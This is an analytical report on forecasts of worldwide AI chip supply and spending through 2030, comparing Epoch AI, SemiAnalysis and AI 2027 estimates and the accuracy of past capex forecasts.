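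None of the three scenarios would supply enough chips for that by the end of 2030. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025, the company would need 445 million by the end of 2029. That is more than the world would have if spending had stayed flat or halved, and 79% of the world's stock if spending had kept growing. By the end of 2030, OpenAI would need 1.78 billion, over 40% more than the largest total in the table.

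The limit comes sooner if more than one lab grows this fast. If Anthropic also quadrupled its compute every year from 1.19 million H100e, the two labs would need 188 million by the end of 2028, out of 195 million worldwide if spending stayed flat.

Writing for Epoch AI in May 2026, Josh You argued that a lab's computing power can grow faster than the chip industry's output only while other users still have chips for the lab to take over. In You's hypothetical example, the two largest labs start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. If four or five labs grew at that rate, they would run out of chips to take over even sooner.

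After that, the labs could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the world's stock did too. By You's calculation, capex would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. If price-performance improves 30% a year, capex would have to triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, nearly the size of the US economy today. In You's view, this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

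If spending stayed flat from 2028, the world's stock of AI chips would still grow 74% that year, 55% in 2029 and 46% in 2030. A lab with a constant share of those chips could scale up its training runs at the same rate, which is far below 4× a year.

### SemiAnalysis's comparison in gigawatts

Patel expects the labs to reach this limit sooner than You does. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he forecast that the world would add 30 GW of AI computing capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027, about 70 GW in 2028 and 90 to 100 GW in 2029. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, compared this supply with the growth of labs that triple their capacity every year. The table shows this comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic, starting from about 2 GW each at the beginning of 2026.

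| Year | World additions | Two labs' capacity at end of year | Added by the two labs | Share of world additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 12 GW | 8 GW | 27% |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 36 GW | 24 GW | 48% |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 108 GW | 72 GW | 103% |
| 2029 | 90–100 GW | 324 GW | 216 GW | Over 200% |

The first two rows agree with Patel's own estimates, which give the two labs about 30% of new capacity in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027. He thought they might take 70% to 80% in 2028. At 75%, they would end that year with about 88 GW, having grown their capacity about 2.5× instead of tripling it.

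OpenAI's growth may slow even earlier. Tripling its capacity would bring it to 18 GW at the end of 2027, but You reports an internal forecast in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. In March, Patel expected it to grow from 6 GW to 12 GW in 2027. Estimates for Anthropic differ more. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes a memo in which OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW a year later. Patel's later estimate for the end of 2026 was above 5 GW.

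SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI agree closely on world supply in 2026 and 2027. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world added 18 GW in 2025. If that amount grows with spending at 70% a year, the world adds 31 GW in 2026 and 52 GW in 2027, almost exactly Patel's numbers. His 70 GW for 2028 is about midway between the 52 GW of the flat scenario and the 88 GW of continued growth. If the world adds another 100 GW in 2030, and computing power per watt improves 30% a year, his forecast comes to roughly 700 million H100e sold by the end of that year.

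They also agree that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing much faster than the industry. Their timing differs mainly because the world's computing power triples every year in You's illustration, whereas the additions Patel projects grow more slowly each year. The slower the world's computing power grows, the sooner fast-growing labs can no longer outgrow it.

Patel's forecasts of capacity and spending are hard to reconcile. He put the cost of a gigawatt at around $50 billion, so 70 GW would cost $3.5 trillion. But he expected capex of "more than $2 trillion" in 2028, which would pay for only about 40 GW at that price. The two forecasts are consistent if a gigawatt costs a little under $30 billion, as S&P Global estimated in 2025. If it costs around $50 billion, either spending will be much larger than he forecast or supply will be closer to the flat scenario.

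### Can two labs buy most of the new chips?

Patel expects the labs to take so large a share because they earn more from a chip than anyone else. Renting a megawatt of computing capacity costs about $10 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic's revenue from a megawatt used for inference has been as high as $50 million, so it can outbid most other users and spend the difference on training.

However, buying most of the world's new capacity would push up the price. Almost anyone can already make money at $10 million to $15 million a megawatt by running an open-weight model on rented chips. Patel thought the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million a megawatt to get 70% of the supply in 2028.

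If they had 100 GW and used 40% of it for inference, they would take in $2 trillion a year at $50 million per megawatt of inference, nearly 20 times their combined revenue in late 2026. That would cover an average rent of at most $20 million per megawatt across the whole fleet, with nothing left for staff or other costs. If rent averaged $25 million, they would need more than $62 million in revenue per megawatt of inference to cover it. Patel thought $70 million to $80 million was possible by the end of 2027. Older contracts at lower rents would bring the average down, but with growth this fast, most of the fleet would be on recent contracts.

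The hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI computing power, could also refuse to rent out so much of it. Patel doubted that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell the labs that much. SemiAnalysis reported that much of Microsoft's capacity goes to OpenAI at about $14 million per megawatt a year, and argued that Microsoft could use it more profitably. Microsoft signed contracts in 2026 for another 10 GW, equal to a seventh of the world's expected additions in 2028, but that capacity starts to arrive only in late 2027.

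Regulation and safety decisions could reduce how much the labs can bid for compute. If a lab holds back its best model, customers can switch to competitors that have matched its older one, and the lab's revenue per megawatt stops growing. Patel said this had already begun in 2026 and could keep the labs from reaching 100 GW.

Dwarkesh Patel raised a different objection, that the chip industry would respond to such high profits by expanding faster. He estimated that $6 billion of fabs could make a gigawatt of chips every year. If each gigawatt earned $100 billion a year, the chips would bring in a total of $1.5 trillion over five years. He argued that AI companies should therefore be willing to pay suppliers to expand.

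Dylan Patel agreed with the principle but not the timing. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for EUV machines, had only recently accepted that it should prepare for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Patel expected no AI company to finance a large expansion there before 2029, because money was already short. The labs might have hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue in 2027, but he put that year's capex at about $2 trillion. Fabs take so long to build that a decision in 2029 would come too late to add many chips by 2030, so the objection is much stronger for the 2030s.

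### Larger runs from the same chips

A lab that can't get a larger share of the world's chips can still use more of its own chips for one training run. Patel estimated that labs use about 40% of their computing capacity for inference, 50% for research and 10% for developing the models they release. He expected the share for inference to fall, because the labs' leaders would rather invest in better models than take the profit. If a lab raised the share of its chips used for the final run from 10% to 80%, the run could be eight times larger. This one-time gain would equal a year and a half of growth at 4× a year.

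Using that many chips at once would also be difficult. According to Patel, Anthropic pre-trained its Mythos model with less than 200 megawatts for about two months, although it had roughly ten times that capacity. That comes to at most 1e27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4, assuming GB200-class chips and 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. Patel said that coordinating training across sites was hard, and that generating more attempts during reinforcement learning didn't necessarily improve the model.

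The memo that Key Context obtained gives OpenAI's target as 30 GW of compute capacity by 2030. OpenAI had identified more than 8 GW of that, and a source told Key Context that the company could see where another 14 GW would come from. Mujtaba, in *OpenAI To Scale-Up AI Compute Capacity To A Whopping 30GW By 2030*, asks whether the semiconductor industry can supply that much. It almost certainly can, since the 28 GW that OpenAI would add over five years is less than Patel expects the world to add in 2026 alone.

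To meet the target, OpenAI's power capacity needs to grow only about 1.7× a year, far below its recent tripling. If computing power per watt improves 30% a year, 30 GW would power about 100 million H100e. That would be 8% of the world's stock at the end of 2030 if spending keeps growing, 23% if it stays flat and 36% if it halves.

In the OpenAI example for 2025, a fifth of the company's chips went into one run. A fifth of the 100 million H100e that OpenAI's plan implies would perform about 1.2e29 FLOP in 180 days of 16-bit training. To reach 2e29 FLOP with the same share, OpenAI would need 160 million H100e by mid-2030, which means increasing its chip stock 2.7× a year. With 100 million, it would have to put about a third of its chips into a single run for six months.

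## How accurate past forecasts were, and what could upset the present ones

Most forecasts from 2024 and 2025 underestimated how much companies would spend on AI and how many chips they would buy. The clearest overestimates were about the size of individual training runs.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how many chips the world would have in that scenario. The estimate of world supply doesn't depend on the scenario's claims about AI abilities. It multiplies two rates:

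**growth in computing power = growth in chip efficiency × growth in chip production**

Dean expected efficiency, meaning speed per unit of silicon area, to keep improving at its historical rate of 1.35× a year, and production to grow 1.65× a year. The production estimate assumed that packaging and memory makers would double their capacity annually, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of about 2.2× a year.

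Dean and Epoch AI use slightly different units. Dean multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, while Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds. The two measures agree for most chips, but the B300 is worth 3.8 H100e on Dean's, which counts its 4-bit speed, and 2.5 on Epoch AI's. Dean also adds up chips produced, so those totals should be compared with chips sold rather than the smaller number already running.

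| Measure | Dean's figure, April 2025 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | Just under 7 million |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 49–53 million |
| Stock, end of 2027 | 100 million | 112–134 million |
| AI data-center spending, 2025 | $400 billion | No matching worldwide figure |
| AI data-center spending, 2026 | $600 billion | About $1 trillion |
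| AI data-center spending, 2027 | $1 trillion | Probably higher |
| AI data-center power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 30 GW |

The ranges for 2026 and 2027 assume that sales of computing power grow 2.2× to 2.5× a year.

Dean's figure for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low because two errors partly cancelled out. Dean overestimated the starting stock by about a quarter, but expected it to double during 2025, when it actually tripled. Without the deduction for harder manufacturing, Dean's method would have given growth of 1.35 × 2, or 2.7× a year, which matches the growth in sales that Epoch AI measured for 2025.

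The spending forecast was much further off. Goldman Sachs estimates $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, two-thirds more than Dean expected. It reaches that total by adjusting hyperscaler capex to include private and foreign companies and leave out spending unrelated to AI. The stock of chips will be only about a quarter larger than forecast, so each dollar has bought less computing power than Dean expected. Dean's figures for 2026 imply $24,000 of spending per new H100e, whereas Goldman's total implies $31,000 to $34,000. Part of that gap may exist because Goldman counts investment outside data centers.

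Dean also expected each H100e to need about 750 watts of data-center power. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1,500 watts, so a utility that planned around Dean's chip forecast would have prepared for only half the load.

Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit output in 2025, and Epoch AI later found that they had. Dean also thought a wafer shortage was very unlikely for three years, but within a year SemiAnalysis ranked 3 nm wafers as the tightest constraint. Dean had treated TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm lines as a single pool and expected AI to use at most about 40% of it by 2027. This estimate did not account for the possibility that chip designers would all move to 3 nm at the same time.

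The forecast for the leading AI company, which Dean assumed would be OpenAI, was accurate on computing costs and chip numbers. It predicted computing costs of $16 billion in 2025, and OpenAI's reported cloud bill was $16.3 billion. It also predicted that the company would be using about 1.6 million H100e in late 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million.

Dean's forecast was much less accurate on training. Dean projected a run of 4e27 FLOP between July 2025 and February 2026, eight times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. Dean had assumed that 40% of the leading company's chips would be used for training runs. As with Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, discussed in the previous section, the total number of chips was easier to predict than the share used for a single run.

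### How its authors have revised it

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's February 2026 review of its own forecasts, reports that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The group's best guess, though it was very unsure, was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5.

The compute forecasts were more accurate than the rest of the scenario. Progress averaged about 65% of the predicted pace when each category of prediction counted equally, and 75% when each of the 15 predictions, seven of them about compute, counted equally.

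The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that the world would have 435 GW of AI computing by 2030, but it is preparing a slower forecast, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI. A draft of *Compute Forecast* put the new figure at 300 GW, but the final version omits it, so the figure may have changed.

If 300 GW is right, forecast growth has slowed by more than the cut from 435 GW suggests, because the starting point has also doubled. Over five years, growing from 15 GW at the end of 2025 to 435 GW requires 96% a year, while growing from 30 GW to 300 GW requires 58%. Europe 2031 attributes the slowdown mainly to the supply of EUV machines and forecasts that annual growth will fall from about 2.2× now to 1.25× by 2031.

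### Analysts' and companies' capex forecasts

Wall Street's forecasts of hyperscaler capex for 2024 and 2025 were much too low. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) notes that the consensus at the start of each year implied growth of about 20%. Capex grew more than 50% in both years.

The forecasts for 2026 were wrong in the same way. The next table compares most of them with the current consensus of about $800 billion for the largest US technology companies. It compares company guidance, which covers four companies, with the midpoint of those companies' October figures.

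| Date | Forecast for 2026 | Amount | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2025 | Analyst consensus | $465 billion | 42% |
| Dec. 2025 | Analyst consensus | $527 billion | 34% |
| Dec. 2025 | IEEE ComSoc, five companies | Over $600 billion | Up to 25% |
| Jan. 2026 | Company guidance, four companies | Over $640 billion | Up to 12% |
| Feb. 2026 | Epoch AI's trend, five companies | $770 billion | 4% |

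The third row comes from IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025). JPMorgan was also too cautious. In October 2025 it expected spending to grow 60% that year and 30% the next (Fortune, 2025), which would have roughly doubled it in two years. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending more than tripling, from $241 billion in 2024 to $777 billion in 2026.

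Companies' own guidance was closer. Early in 2026 it far exceeded analysts' expectations, according to CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, but it still had to rise. Platformonomics lists total guidance of more than $640 billion in January, $720 billion to $745 billion in July, and $720 billion to $740 billion in October. The January total includes an estimate for Microsoft rather than the company's own guidance.

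One Wall Street analysis came close. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs compared AI with earlier technology booms and estimated that spending in 2026 could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion. That would have brought it to $727 billion, about 9% below the current figure.

Epoch AI's simple trend line was the most accurate. It also projected spending of $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, against an actual $156.1 billion. But the trend starts in 2023, so it has been tested only during one boom. The same method would have missed the fall in spending in 2023. In Vanguard's figures, spending rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $159 billion in 2022, or 28% a year. Extending that trend would have given $204 billion for 2023, about a third more than the $154 billion companies spent.

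### Forecasts of packaging capacity

TSMC's 2024 plan to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year was also too low. That rate would raise capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 59,000 three years later. Epoch AI now expects about 100,000 by then, or growth of 90% a year.

Average growth was therefore near the top of Epoch AI's 2024 forecast range of 30% to 100% a year. But growth slowed from about 120% a year through 2025 to 43% in 2026, as wafers replaced packaging as the tightest constraint. Extrapolating from the first two years would have given a forecast of more than 150,000 wafers a month by now.

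### Why most of the errors ran in one direction

FactSet observes that analysts have raised their estimates in line with company guidance. Their forecasts are therefore as cautious as that guidance. Companies base their guidance mainly on projects they have already approved, and they approved more as demand grew. Forecasters underestimated that demand too. In a 2025 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, they predicted about half the actual combined revenue of leading AI companies.

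Higher prices account for some of the forecasting error. According to Telecompaper, TrendForce recently raised its forecast of 2027 capex growth for nine companies from 50% to 60%, which adds almost $100 billion to their projected spending. Some of that money will cover higher component prices and buy no extra computing power.

The misses of 2024, 2025 and 2026 all reflect the same surge in demand, so they are closer to one observation than three and don't justify adding 30% to every current forecast. The reasons for expecting a slowdown are also better now. Analysts who predicted one in 2024 mostly assumed that growth would return to normal. Europe 2031 predicts one because of the number of EUV machines, which cloud companies can't quickly increase by spending more.

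The consensus remains vulnerable in its nearly flat later years, though, because analysts have few company plans to follow that far ahead.

### How errors in growth rates add up

A small error in annual growth becomes a large one over four years. If the true rate differs from the forecast by *e* every year, then:

**actual result ÷ forecast = ((1 + growth + e) ÷ (1 + growth))^years**

The table shows how far the result after four years would be from the forecast.

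| Forecast growth per year | 20 points lower | 10 points lower | 10 points higher | 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −49% | −27% | +35% | +77% |
| 70% | −39% | −22% | +26% | +56% |
| 120% | −32% | −17% | +19% | +42% |

The first row roughly fits computing power bought on a flat budget, and the last row roughly fits recent growth in sales. The same error matters more when growth is slow, so forecasts that assume a slowdown need wider ranges in percentage terms.

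The consensus growth forecast was off by at least 30 percentage points in both 2024 and 2025. If growth were 50% a year for four years instead of the forecast 20%, the amount in the fourth year would be 2.4 times the forecast.

The table assumes that the error repeats every year. If it were random from year to year, high years would partly offset low ones, and the typical error after four years would be about half as large. The record of capex forecasts supports the more pessimistic assumption, because a surge in demand that surprises forecasters one year usually continues into the next.

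### Why ranges can't simply be multiplied

Forecasts of chip supply combine several uncertain inputs whose errors are related. For example, spending in 2030 could be half or double the central estimate, and the price per H100e could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The resulting uncertainty in the number of chips depends partly on how these two errors are correlated.

Combining the most extreme values of both inputs gives a range of a factor of 3 in either direction. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because both inputs would rarely be at their extremes together. Adding the squares of the logarithms of the two error factors, taking the square root and converting back gives a factor of about 2.2.

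However, spending and prices both rise when buyers compete for scarce chips and memory, so their effects partly cancel out. With a correlation of 0.8 between them, the range narrows to a factor of about 1.6. The 2026 figures for AI 2027 fit this pattern, since spending exceeded the forecast by much more than the stock of chips did.

Correlated errors widen the range for the size of a training run. The number of chips a lab has is the world's stock multiplied by the lab's share. Disappointing AI revenue would reduce both, because cloud companies would buy fewer chips and the lab could afford a smaller share of them. With the same two ranges and the same correlation, but errors that reinforce each other, the factor is about 2.8.

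The balance between supply and demand is less uncertain than either one alone, because a boom that fills data centers with chips also gives labs the money and motive to train larger models. Low chip supply is therefore unlikely to coincide with high training demand, unless something physical cuts the supply.

### Events that a trend line leaves out

Published forecasts seldom include probabilities for the events below. The table shows how large their effects could be, measured against the scenario in which spending stays flat from 2028 and the world has bought 442 million H100e by the end of 2030.

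| Event | Part of the forecast it changes first | Illustrative size |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment halves in 2028 | Chip purchases | 277 million H100e, or 37% fewer |
| Taiwan crisis cuts chip supply by 90% from 2028 | Chip production | 145 million H100e, or 67% fewer |
| Tighter export controls | Which countries get the chips | World total changes little |
| Long memory shortage halves price-performance gains | Price | 294 million H100e, or 33% fewer |
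| One-year halt in larger training runs | Training demand | Largest run 4 to 5 times smaller |
| Sudden efficiency gains | Chips needed per task | Could raise or lower demand |

A fall in investment could upset the present forecasts. In past investment cycles, companies kept investing even as borrowing became more expensive, then cut back when the next project no longer earned more than its financing cost (S&P Global, 2026). Ben Snider, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, estimated that if the hyperscalers' capex averaged $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027, they would need more than $1 trillion in annual profit to maintain their usual returns (Fortune, 2026). Analysts expected a profit of $450 billion for 2026. Average capex for those three years now looks like $765 billion, which at the same ratio would require over $1.5 trillion in annual profit.

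Investment has also become more concentrated. Analysts expect the five hyperscalers to account for 52% of all capex by S&P 500 companies in 2028, up from 13% in 2020. With so few buyers, the whole market could reverse if two or three companies changed their plans.

**A Taiwan crisis.** A blockade or war could stop TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which make most of the world's advanced chips. The 90% cut in the table matches TSMC's market share. The actual loss would be smaller if plants in Arizona and Japan kept working, but larger if they couldn't get parts or packaging from Taiwan.

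Chips already in data centers would keep running wherever owners could find spare parts. With 134 million H100e sold by March 2030, a 2e29 FLOP run would need about a quarter of the world's stock, compared with a tenth in the flat scenario. The run would still be physically possible, but chip prices would probably rise so much that few developers could justify it. Of the events considered here, this one would cause the largest forecast error, and it can't be predicted from past sales data.

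Export controls change each country's share of AI chips more than the world total, because while demand exceeds supply, chips that American companies can't sell to China go to other customers. About 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to China, which limits how much the controls could redirect. Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share of AI power capacity will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031 as its own production grows. By the same estimate, China's current share is only about 5% when measured in H100 equivalents, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Dean expected controls to have little effect on China's share because of weak enforcement and smuggling.

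A memory shortage makes every server more expensive, so capital expenditure can match its forecast while chip purchases fall short of the forecast based on it. The figure in the table is based on the assumption that the annual gain in computing power per dollar falls from 30% to 15%.

Laws or agreements that slow training could upset the present forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. It presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

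Limits on training would immediately reduce training demand, while fabs and data centers under construction would still open. Supply would then depend on demand for inference. If customers kept buying AI services, labs could shift their chips to serving them, and chip sales might hardly change. If investors had been paying mainly for the chance to build much stronger models, they would cut back, causing the fall in investment described above. Fitzgerald's own forecast of $1 trillion in 2027 is conditional on no serious "pacing" of AI.

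Sudden efficiency gains could upset the forecasts, because better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips. Meta expects to improve the cost efficiency of its Muse model more than tenfold within a year. It would need fewer chips to run Muse if use grew less than tenfold, but more if use grew faster than efficiency.

CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* argues that efficiency won't reduce investment, and points to early 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek showed that it could train a strong model cheaply. OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate project at about the same time. Stargate is weak evidence, since its planning must have begun before DeepSeek's best-known model came out. The 73% rise in hyperscaler capex over the rest of that year is much stronger evidence. But chips were scarce then, and customers were waiting for any capacity that efficiency freed.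 The same efficiency gain during a glut would leave chips idle and could push rents below what owners need to pay their lenders.
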